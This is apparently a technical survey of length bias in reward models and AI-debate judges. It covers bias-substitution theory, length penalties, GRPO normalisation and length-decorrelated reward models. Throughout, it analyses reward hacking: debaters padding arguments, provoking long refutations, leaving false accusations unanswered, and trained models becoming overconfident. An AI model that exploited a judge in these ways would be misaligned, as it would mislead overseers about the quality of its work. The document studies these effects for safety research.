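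Emphasis can also rise because many training pipelines divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep training stable. Suppose length and emphasis vary independently and contribute standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 to the judge's log-odds, with everything else constant. The total standard deviation is 0.5, because variances add. An exact length correction reduces it to 0.4, so the pipeline divides by 0.4 instead of 0.5. Each unit of emphasis then adds 25% more to the debater's reward, although the judge hasn't changed.

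### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original score and the other on the corrected score. Both start from the same reference model and use the same $\beta$. The classification depends on the change in true quality, $\Delta J$, and the change $\Delta_j$ in the average of each spurious feature that the correction did not target. A feature is spurious if true quality does not, on average, depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

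| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Some other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to mistake for plain success. The debaters are better overall, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the habit they picked up during training.

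The definition of bias substitution is broader than its name suggests, because a change in either direction counts. In the two-row example, substance is equal throughout, so both rows are neutral bias substitution, even the one where emphasis fell from 98% to 72%. Readers therefore need the direction of the change as well as the label to tell whether debaters have found a new trick.

A feature that carries some real information about quality also doesn't count as spurious under this definition, so a shift towards overusing it never counts as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their classification as conservative.

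In debate self-play, the two debaters' rewards always sum to one, so the average reward is 0.5 however good or bad the arguments are. Tracking true quality therefore requires an outside measure, such as the share of correct solutions or the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Why audit data cannot settle the matter

The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on audit data alone can distinguish between success, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs of texts, style-controlled accuracy and any combination of them. The theorem holds even if the audit includes the true quality of every text, which nobody has in practice.

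The proof builds four situations that look identical in the audit but lead to different results in training. Each text has three features, here called length, emphasis and substance. True quality is substance alone, while the judge's score is the sum of all three. In the audit data, the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The regression gives each feature a coefficient of one, so correcting for length leaves emphasis plus substance.

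The four situations differ only in the reference policy. In each, the features again follow bell curves with mean zero and the same spread, but they may be correlated. Training multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, this shifts the distribution without changing its shape, and correlated features shift together. The new means are $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $c$ is the vector of weights and $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix.

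Taking length out of the reward therefore changes average emphasis by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average substance by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{12}$ and $\Sigma_{13}$ are the correlations of length with emphasis and with substance, respectively.

| Length–emphasis correlation | Length–substance correlation | Change in emphasis | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5/\beta$ | Success |
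| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $+0.5/\beta$ | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $-0.1/\beta$ | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Overcorrection |

The 0.1 stands for any small positive number. The audit data, the judge's score, the correction and the definition of quality are the same in every row. Any number computed from them must also be the same, so the trainer cannot use it to tell which row applies. If both correlations were zero, the correction would change neither emphasis nor quality, which is the "no effect" outcome.

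Emphasis falls in the row for bias substitution, but the proof doesn't depend on that. Changing the length–emphasis correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes emphasis rise by the same amount and doesn't change the rest of the row.

This theorem shows that harmful cases can arise but doesn't estimate how often. It also depends on the audit data differing from the reference policy's own writing. If the audit texts are samples from the reference policy, a trainer who knows $\beta$ can reweight them by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy will write. This works badly when training changes the policy a lot. With $\beta=0.05$, a text whose reward is 0.5 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few samples determine the estimate. In debate, reweighting also assumes that the opponent stays the same, but in self-play the opponent is learning too. Measuring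 quality and the other features on texts from the trained policies is more dependable, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that it is enough to tell the outcomes apart.

### What a correction does to the game

A correction can also change the rules of debate, depending on whose words it penalizes. Let $\ell$ be the judge's log-odds for Alice, $L_A$ and $L_B$ the lengths of the two arguments, and $\lambda$ the penalty per word. Suppose the debaters' rewards are in log-odds, as in Anthropic's runs, so that Alice receives $\ell$ and Bob $-\ell$ before any correction.

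A correction on the difference in length gives

$$r_A=\ell-\lambda(L_A-L_B),\qquad r_B=-\ell-\lambda(L_B-L_A).$$

These sum to zero, so one side's gain is still the other's loss. If each side instead pays for its own words, the rewards are

$$r'_A=\ell-\lambda L_A,\qquad r'_B=-\ell-\lambda L_B,$$

and they sum to $-\lambda(L_A+L_B)$. Both debaters now do better when the whole debate is short. This may be harmless, but a constant-sum game has no outcome that both players prefer to another, and so leaves them nothing to cooperate on. The charge on each side's own words gives up that property.

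If the debaters write simultaneously, the choice makes no difference to how either should play. Alice's two rewards differ by $\lambda L_B$, and nothing she writes can affect the length of an argument that Bob is writing at the same time. The extra term is a constant from her point of view. Her best responses are the same under both rules, and so are Bob's, which means that the two games have the same equilibria. (The match is looser if the trainer converts the adjusted log-odds back into a probability. It then holds against an opponent who always writes the same thing, but can fail against one whose arguments vary.)

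This equivalence fails when the debaters take turns. When Bob replies to Alice, the length of his reply depends on what she wrote, and the difference rule credits her with $\lambda$ for every word of it. Suppose she adds a baseless 20-word accusation, and Bob needs 120 plain words to refute it completely. The substance of the debate is then the same as it was before the accusation. With the judge from the earlier example, whose true bias is 0.002 per word, Alice's log-odds change as follows.

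| Rule | Charge of 0.002 per word | Charge of 0.004 per word |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Difference in length | 0 | +0.20 |
| Each side's own length | −0.24 | −0.28 |

At the right rate, the correction Alice receives for Bob's words offsets the judge's preference for his longer reply, so she gains nothing by provoking him. At the fitted rate, the correction is too large, and her accusation gains her 0.20, enough to raise her chance of winning an even debate from 50% to 55%. The difference rule therefore rewards provoking a long reply whenever the correction per word exceeds the judge's actual bias, which can happen when the regression omits emphasis.

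Penalizing each side for its own words removes this incentive but creates the opposite one. The judge's preference for long replies still hurts Alice, so she has a reason to avoid any claim that invites one, even a sound claim that deserves discussion.

The last speaker faces the same incentives under both rules, because the opponent's length is already fixed. In games like those of Kenton and colleagues, where a critic responds to a solution, only the debater who writes the solution would therefore have an added incentive under the difference rule to make it so convoluted that criticising it takes many words.

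### When the honest side needs more words

Extra words are often useful, though the calculations so far have mostly treated them as worthless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues in which reward-model scores rose with length when the added words carried information. They also cite Bu and colleagues, who tested two ways of removing the effect of length from reward models. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

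Longer answers can be better in one way and worse in another. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a checklist of criteria. Independent judges then rated it higher than before on completeness, but lower on factual correctness and conciseness. This was a single run, so the result is only suggestive.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, hoped to run randomised trials of the effect of length, because a regression cannot separate explanation from padding. A debate trainer could try something similar by inserting empty sentences into randomly chosen arguments and measuring how far the judge's log-odds move. This would estimate how much the judge rewards padding, the part of the length effect that most clearly should be removed.

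Debate makes the problem worse because honest and dishonest arguments may need different amounts of space. The accusation "This proof divides by zero" takes five words, but showing that the denominator can never be zero may take a paragraph. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim is about difficulty, and a refutation that is easy to find can still be much longer than the lie.

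If the plain 300-word argument in the earlier example is the honest one, and its extra 150 words fully deserve the 0.3 that the judge gives them, the emphatic 150-word argument should win 43% of the time. It wins 55% on the raw verdict, 62% after the smaller length correction and 69% after the larger one. Any penalty for length, however small, pushes its win rate further above 43%. Correcting for emphasis alone would give exactly 43%.

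Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. A trainer may subtract too much of a real bias, in which case a smaller correction does better than none. Or the feature being corrected for may carry real information, in which case even a smaller correction may never be better than none. They suggest trying several partial corrections to see which case applies. In debates, the judge's preference for length is probably only partly deserved, so a partial correction seems most likely to help.

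An excessive length correction most hurts the debater who has to do the explaining. Suppose Alice makes ten baseless 20-word accusations, each worth 0.2 in log-odds if Bob ignores it, and Bob needs 120 words to refute each one. The judge's true bias is 0.002 per word, but the trainer subtracts 0.004. If Bob answers everything, the adjusted verdict favours Alice by 2.0, entirely because of the excess correction. If he ignores everything, it favours her by 1.6. A full answer would have brought the debate back to even under the right correction, but under this one Bob, the honest debater, does better to leave all ten false accusations unanswered, and training will teach him to do so.

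## Length penalties subtracted from the reward

The simplest way to correct for length is to subtract a hand-chosen penalty from the reward, with no regression. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the corrections in their theory, except that a fixed number replaces the estimated effect of length. Such penalties are common in ordinary language-model training, so there is some evidence about their effects. The results seem to depend at least as much on the penalty's strength as on its formula, and the training algorithm can silently change that strength.

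### Three forms of penalty

Let $R$ be the reward before any penalty and $\ell$ the length of the text. A linear charge takes the same amount for every word:

$$R-\lambda\ell.$$

A charge beyond a limit is zero up to a length $a$, rises steadily to a maximum $c$ at length $b$, and stays there:

$$R-c\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\ell-a}{b-a}\Big)\Big).$$

DAPO, a recipe for training models on reasoning problems, has a charge of this shape. The third form shrinks the reward instead of subtracting from it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, call it Group Relative Reward Rescaling:

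$$\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the texts that the model has just written for the same prompt.

To compare them, suppose a debater's reward is the judge's probability and the average argument has 300 words. The linear penalty is 0.001 per word. The second penalty starts at 300 words and reaches its maximum of 0.4 at 500. The rescaling uses $\alpha=0.33$. The table shows how much one more 20-word sentence lowers the reward if the verdict stays the same.

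| Penalty | At 200 words | At 400 words | At 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear charge | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Charge beyond a limit | 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Rescaling, verdict of 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Rescaling, verdict of 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the earlier examples, the judge's log-odds rise by 0.004 per word, so an empty 20-word sentence adds 0.020 to the verdict in an even debate. The linear penalty cancels that exactly. At a verdict of 0.8 or 0.2, the same sentence adds only about 0.013, so the penalty is too high. The penalty can't match the bias at every verdict because it subtracts a fixed amount of probability per word, while the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

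The penalty for exceeding a length limit starts at 300 words and stops rising at 500, so it doesn't discourage padding outside that range. A debater that already writes 600 words, for example, gets the same penalty after cutting a sentence or two.

Rescaling imposes a larger length penalty when the reward is higher. This suits mathematics problems, where a wrong answer scores zero and loses nothing for its length, so the model has no incentive to give up early on hard problems. In a debate, however, padding benefits the losing side most. At 200 words, after counting the judge's bias, an empty sentence lowers the reward of a debater with a verdict of 0.8 by about 0.002 but raises the reward of one with a verdict of 0.2 by about 0.008.

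Rescaling also goes wrong if rewards can be negative, because shrinking a negative reward raises it towards zero. Under Anthropic's log-odds rewards, the debater the judge disfavours has a negative reward, so rescaling would reward it for writing more.

### How group normalisation changes the charge

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Like the algorithm in the runs of Wells and colleagues, it compares each text's reward with the average for a group of texts written for the same prompt, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation:

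$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is called the advantage.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies the length penalty when texts differ only in length. Suppose four arguments with the same verdict have 280, 300, 300 and 320 words. With a linear penalty of 0.001 per word, their rewards differ by at most 0.04, but their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In a group where two debaters win outright and two lose, the advantages are 1 and −1 before any length penalty. Being 20 words from the average in the first group therefore affects training more than winning the debate does in the second.

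Cutting the penalty to 0.00001 per word would leave those four advantages the same. If only length varies, then $A_i=-(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\sigma_\ell$, which does not depend on $\lambda$. *APR* (2026) identifies this problem in training on reasoning tasks and avoids it by discarding groups of correct answers that differ only in length. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, avoid it by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example then become 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02.

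Small groups make this worse. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two texts per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. If two arguments are equally good but one is a single word longer, the longer one is then penalized as much as if it had lost the debate.

Strict length limits can also let a few rare successes dominate an update. If only one of eight attempts reaches the right answer within the limit, its advantage is about 2.65. *TRiMS* (2026) finds that this makes training unstable, and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts instead. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each component of the reward separately before adding them up. If the trainer weights the components after normalising them, the size of the length penalty matters again, but a spread of 20 words in one group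 would count as much as a spread of 500 in another.

In debate, a length penalty is most dangerous when the judge stops telling good arguments from bad ones. If the judge grows increasingly harsh, as it did in Wells and colleagues' runs, and rejects all eight solutions in a group, the verdicts provide no training signal. With a length penalty and full normalisation, the solver would still get a strong signal from that group, but would learn only to write less.

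GRPO can also favour length by itself. In its original form, it averages over the tokens of each text, so each token in a long text gets a smaller push than one in a short text. Training therefore discourages each token of a long losing argument less than each token of a short one. Kassenaar and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues that attributes the growth of long wrong answers to this averaging. The judge may be only part of the cause if debaters' arguments get longer.

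### A linear charge that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with a linear charge. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, with at most 256 tokens per answer, and a fixed reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored them. The reward was

$$\tilde R=R_{\text{RM}}-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ the number of tokens. The researchers tried $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and trained every model for 600 steps. At $\lambda=8$, a 20-token sentence has to raise the score by 1.6 points to pay for itself.

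They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. A separate test of sycophancy measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user questioned it. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
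|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
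| Correct answers dropped | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. At $\lambda=8$, the models wrote less, stated more confidence and got fewer trivia questions right, and their stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were correct. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly.

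Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, in which a bias toward confidence replaces the bias toward length. They attribute it to the length penalty reinforcing reward models' existing bias against hedging. They did not directly check whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained models' answers.

The explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the much larger fall in accuracy. Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=8$, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for 0.04. A trivia answer takes a few words with or without a hedge, so it isn't obvious why a length penalty should make so many more answers wrong.

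The wide interval for accuracy, from 0.29 to 0.52, also shows that the four runs at $\lambda=8$ differed a lot, since sampling error on 1,000 questions would account for only about three points either way. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

The runs without a length penalty stayed close to the starting model on confidence and accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. But every run had a 256-token cap, and the model already averaged 192 tokens, so it had little room to pad. The experiment therefore compares a penalty plus a cap with a cap alone, when there was little padding to remove. The penalty might do less damage where outputs contain more padding.

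Longer training could increase it. The KL coefficient was 0.02, so by the training formula, leaving normalisation aside, $\lambda=8$ would eventually divide the odds of a text by about 55 for each extra token if the score stayed the same. Mean length had fallen by only 34 tokens, so the runs ended long before that point.

Miao and colleagues, whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, tested a similar length penalty on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and the win rates still fell late in training. They noticed over-cautious refusals, almost the opposite of overconfidence, but did not measure these against a run without the penalty. The habit that replaces padding may therefore vary with the model and the reward.

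Wang and colleagues looked for other flaws in the reward model that Lamparth's team used. They rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger model's judgments. For 10 of the 17 features they tested, the reward model gave a higher score to the version that the stronger model judged worse. One was a made-up quotation from a named official. Such quotations would be a serious problem in a debate, and a length penalty does nothing to prevent them, although the test doesn't show that a model in training would learn to write them.

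### Rescaling with a much weaker charge

Li and colleagues used the same reward model and got much better results. They trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, in its mode without hidden reasoning. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, each of up to 4,096 tokens, for 400 steps. The reward before rescaling was

$$R=\sigma\big(\text{score of the answer}-\text{score of a reference answer}\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the answer beats the reference, so it resembles the verdict in a debate against a fixed opponent.

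The researchers tested the models on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers to difficult user requests, and on AlpacaEval with its length correction.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

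Plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while rescaling gave slightly higher scores at almost the original length. The results for the smaller Qwen3-4B show why correcting for length matters. Plain GRPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 40.1 to 33.9. With rescaling, the two scores were 85.9 and 44.1.

In these chat experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so doubling an answer from the average length cut its reward by only about 0.13%. Li and colleagues chose this value in a short calibration phase, looking for the largest $\alpha$ at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length would still score at least as well as the group average in about 99.9% of groups. They also dropped groups in which every answer had the top reward, because such groups fail this condition unless all their answers are equally long.

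Such a small length penalty can work because group normalisation magnifies it when the answers in a group are about equally good. The sigmoid in the reward also makes the penalty relatively more important when an answer is far better than the reference, because $R$ is then close to 1 and further improvements barely raise it.

The effect of an extra token on the reward varies greatly with the answer's score. For an answer of about 1,170 tokens that scores the same as the reference, one more token lowers the reward by the equivalent of roughly 0.000002 points on the reward model's scale. If the answer scores ten points higher, one more token lowers it by about 0.025 points. In the Llama experiment, the penalty at $\lambda=8$ was 0.08 points per token from the first step, however good the answer was.

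This could explain why answers in the rescaled runs first grew longer and then shrank. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to rescaling's larger penalty on good answers. But $R$ only doubles between an even match and a certain win, so most of the change in the penalty seems to come from the sigmoid. Still, they report that subtracted penalties reduced the task reward at every strength they tried, so multiplying may have a separate advantage.

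The results show that a trainer can prevent padding and still get high scores from a model judge. However, the study did not measure the chat models' confidence, calibration or factual accuracy, so it cannot show whether they became overconfident, as the Llama models did. The Arena-Hard scores had no length correction, and the AlpacaEval correction covers only length. If the judges in these benchmarks give confident answers higher scores, a model that stopped hedging would score higher on both.

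### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Many models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer. If the judge never sees this reasoning, its length can't sway the verdict, so penalizing that length saves computing time but doesn't correct any bias. The penalty may also lead the model to skip steps it needs.

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents, with a reward based on the share of a checklist that each answer satisfied. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on CL-bench, a test of this skill, from 22.8% to 24.6%, but it also made the model's output longer. The median length of its reasoning rose from 7,626 to 10,481 tokens, and that of its answers from 1,492 to 2,569.

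A second run penalised reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, with the reward falling to zero at 16,000. Accuracy dropped to 20.9%, below where it had been before reinforcement learning. Median reasoning fell to 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty began, so a limit that looks generous can still affect texts well below it. Answers also shrank, to 1,754 tokens, although the penalty applied to the reasoning. This was the only such penalty tested, and a gentler one might have done less harm.

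A moderate length penalty can even improve accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. With plain GRPO, the model scored 39.6% using 13,054 tokens per problem. Rescaling with $\alpha=0.33$ raised the score to 45.2% and cut usage to 8,381 tokens. At $\alpha=1$, the model used 6,316 tokens, but its score fell to 34.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that moderate rescaling helps because the reward spreads over fewer useless steps.

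The effect of limiting length also depends on how hard the problems are. In a separate comparison, a hard limit of 4,000 tokens cut accuracy on the same contest from 41.0% to 32.5%, but lowered accuracy on the easier MATH500 problems by less than a point. Another method, which measured each answer's length in standard deviations from the group average, left the AIME score about the same but cut the MATH500 score from 87.2% to as low as 60.5%. On easy problems the model's answers are about equally long, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens bring a heavy penalty.

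Kassenaar and colleagues let a model choose among little, brief and extended reasoning, and penalized length only in the first two modes. Average length on MATH500 fell by 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

A length penalty on the visible answer is better justified, because a judge sees that answer. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of problems with known answers and open-ended requests. A reward model scored responses to the open-ended requests from −5 to 5. Without a length penalty, the visible answers to these requests grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

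Two length penalties reduced the reward for these requests. One applied when the answer was more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, and the other when the answer exceeded 1,024 tokens. With both in place, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than before. The comparison covers only lengths, so it shows that the penalties controlled padding but not whether the answers improved.

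The details of such a formula can create odd incentives. The second penalty is 0.0005 per token after weighting, but once an answer passes 1,024 tokens, it applies to every token in the answer. A sentence that takes an answer from 1,010 to 1,030 tokens therefore lowers the reward by about 0.5 points, while the next 20 tokens lower it by 0.01. A model can also avoid the first penalty by padding its reasoning. In a debate where the judge sees only the arguments, this padding would waste computing time but would not affect the verdict.

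When the judge doesn't see the players' private reasoning, as in the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, a debate trainer can apply the length penalty only to the solution and critique. This would address the judge's bias without discouraging the players from checking their work.

### With an opponent present

All these experiments had a single writer and no opponent to challenge a confident mistake. A debate opponent gains by exposing such mistakes, so dropping hedges may increase a debater's reward less than it did for the Llama models.

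An opponent can keep a debater honest about its confidence only if it finds the debater's mistake and convinces the judge of it. A length penalty makes this harder when the refutation takes more words than the claim. The opponent also trains under the same penalty and may drop its own hedges. The judge would then hear two confident debaters and could infer little from their confidence about who is right. The critics trained by Wells and colleagues learned to condemn correct and incorrect work alike even without a length penalty, which suggests that having an opponent is not enough to keep debaters honest about their confidence.

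Lamparth and colleagues asked for numerical probabilities on trivia questions, whereas a debater can sway a judge by showing confidence through its wording. A model could state higher probabilities without arguing more forcefully, or the reverse. Their experiment gives trainers a good reason to track debaters' confidence and accuracy under a length penalty, but it doesn't show how either will change once an opponent can reply.

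## Reward models that separate length from quality

A trainer who uses a length penalty has to choose its size, and the right size changes as the model's writing changes. The alternative is to build the correction into the reward model so that its score depends less on length. The evidence for this approach comes from ordinary language-model training, and nobody appears to have tried it on a debate judge.

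### Two heads on one network

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that most later work builds on or competes with. An ordinary reward model is a language model with an extra layer, called a head, that converts the network's internal representation of a text into one number. ODIN puts two heads on the same network, one for a quality score $r^Q$ and one for a length score $r^L$.

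The training data are human comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model applies to the sum of the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\big[r^Q(y_w)+r^L(y_w)\big]-\big[r^Q(y_l)+r^L(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

This term alone achieves nothing. Both heads are linear, so a single head could produce the same sum, and the comparisons don't show how to divide it. A length term decides the division:

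$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}}=\big|\rho(r^Q,n)\big|-\rho(r^L,n).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Minimising this term pushes the length score's correlation with length towards 1 and the quality score's correlation with length towards zero.

The last term is $|W_QW_L^\top|$, where $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads. It is zero when the heads read from perpendicular directions in the network's representation. A quality head with all its weights at zero would minimise both this term and its half of the length term, so the researchers normalise the weights to prevent this. They then add all the terms with equal weight.

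During reinforcement learning, the trainer discards the length head and rewards the policy with $r^Q$ alone. In the earlier debate example, Alice's log-odds of 1.10 would ideally split into 0.60 from the length head and 0.50 from the quality head. The length head accounts for the effect of length, as the length coefficient does in a leaderboard regression, but the network learns it together with everything else.

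Chen and colleagues trained ODIN from the open chat model Vicuna-7B on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. On held-out comparisons, a rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

ODIN favoured the longer answer less often than an ordinary reward model did, but still more often than the people whose votes it learned from. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. In those pairs, ODIN agreed with them 82.4% of the time, against 86.8% for the ordinary model. Where people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed 45.4% of the time, against 39.3%. These figures imply that ODIN favoured the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

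The form of the length term probably explains this. It measures the correlation between score and length across a batch of answers to many prompts, separately for the preferred and the rejected answers, so it never compares the lengths of two answers to the same prompt. A score can be uncorrelated with length over the whole batch and still be higher for the longer answer to most prompts.

### ODIN's results at matched length

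Chen and colleagues then trained Vicuna-7B against each reward model using both PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ReMax, a simpler one. ReMax compares the reward of each sampled answer with the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 300 prompts with those of the original Vicuna. Because GPT-4 prefers long answers, the researchers ran each method with many different settings and compared the best scores the methods reached at each average answer length. With both algorithms, ODIN's best scores were higher than the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up; Vicuna's own average was 220. This was true even though the researchers also gave the ordinary reward model length penalties, caps on extreme rewards and a larger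 search over settings.

Eight students also compared answers from models matched at three average lengths, from about 220 to 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by a wider margin at greater lengths. In one published example, the models were asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The model trained with PPO and a length penalty used 69 tokens to correct the sum and add pleasantries, while the ODIN model corrected it in 18.

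Matching for length is a strength of this study because it removes the most obvious way to fool a judge. But the study used only one starting model, and taking the best run at each length picks up lucky runs as well as good ones. The baselines had more runs, so this should have helped them at least as much. The students had guidelines to value brevity and directness, which favours a model trained to avoid padding. Nobody measured whether the ODIN models had become more confident or emphatic.

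### Putting some length back

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that ODIN treats length as noise on every prompt. A request to explain something simply may deserve a long answer, while a narrow factual question does not. Their reward model keeps both of ODIN's heads and adds a third, which reads only the prompt $x$ and outputs a weight:

$$r(x,y)=r^Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r^L(x,y).$$

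They also train the quality and length heads to predict people's preferences separately, and they keep the length head during reinforcement learning. The table shows their results on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Vicuna-7B averaged 198 tokens before training.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where people preferred the longer answer | Errors where people preferred the shorter answer | Mean tokens after PPO |
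|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

GPT-4o then compared each policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward model. The adaptive policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%.

The adaptive model's advantage in accuracy over the ordinary reward model disappeared when Bu and colleagues started from Llama-3 8B or Vicuna-13B, though the adaptive model still beat ODIN with these models. They also mention that some combinations of model and data showed no length hacking in preliminary experiments.

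It is harder to tell when people need a long answer. Bu and colleagues call a comparison "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did. These labels depend on which answer won, so a prompt that called for detail gets the same label as one where padding swayed the raters. If padding sways raters more often on some topics, $w(x)$ can learn to reward length more on those topics.

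### Fitting the shape of the bias

ODIN's length term measures a linear relation between length and score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to fit the shape of that relation instead. The method, FiMi-RM, starts by training an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. A small fitting network, given only the length of each answer, then learns to output a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. In the last stage, training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The reward model learns to predict human preferences while keeping its score uncorrelated with the fitting network's output, and the fitting network learns to fit whatever length bias remains.

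The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in places dipped slightly for the longest answers. In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge's length bias levelled off at 300 words. If a real debate judge's bias levelled off as early as it did in these reward models, a constant penalty per word would be wrong for most speeches.

Zhao and colleagues used 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it depended much less on whether people preferred the shorter or the longer answer. With Gemma2-9B as the starting model, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 66.4% when people preferred the shorter answer and fell from 80.9% to 69.1% when they preferred the longer one.

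The published accuracies allow an estimate of how often each reward model favours the longer of two answers. The human share for WebGPT is itself an estimate from these accuracies.

| Data and starting model | People | Ordinary reward model | ODIN | Newer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B | 66% | 78% | 73% | – |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | about 60% | 74% | 49% | 60% (adaptive weight) |
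| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% (FiMi-RM) |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B | 58% | 69% | 63% | 54% (FiMi-RM) |

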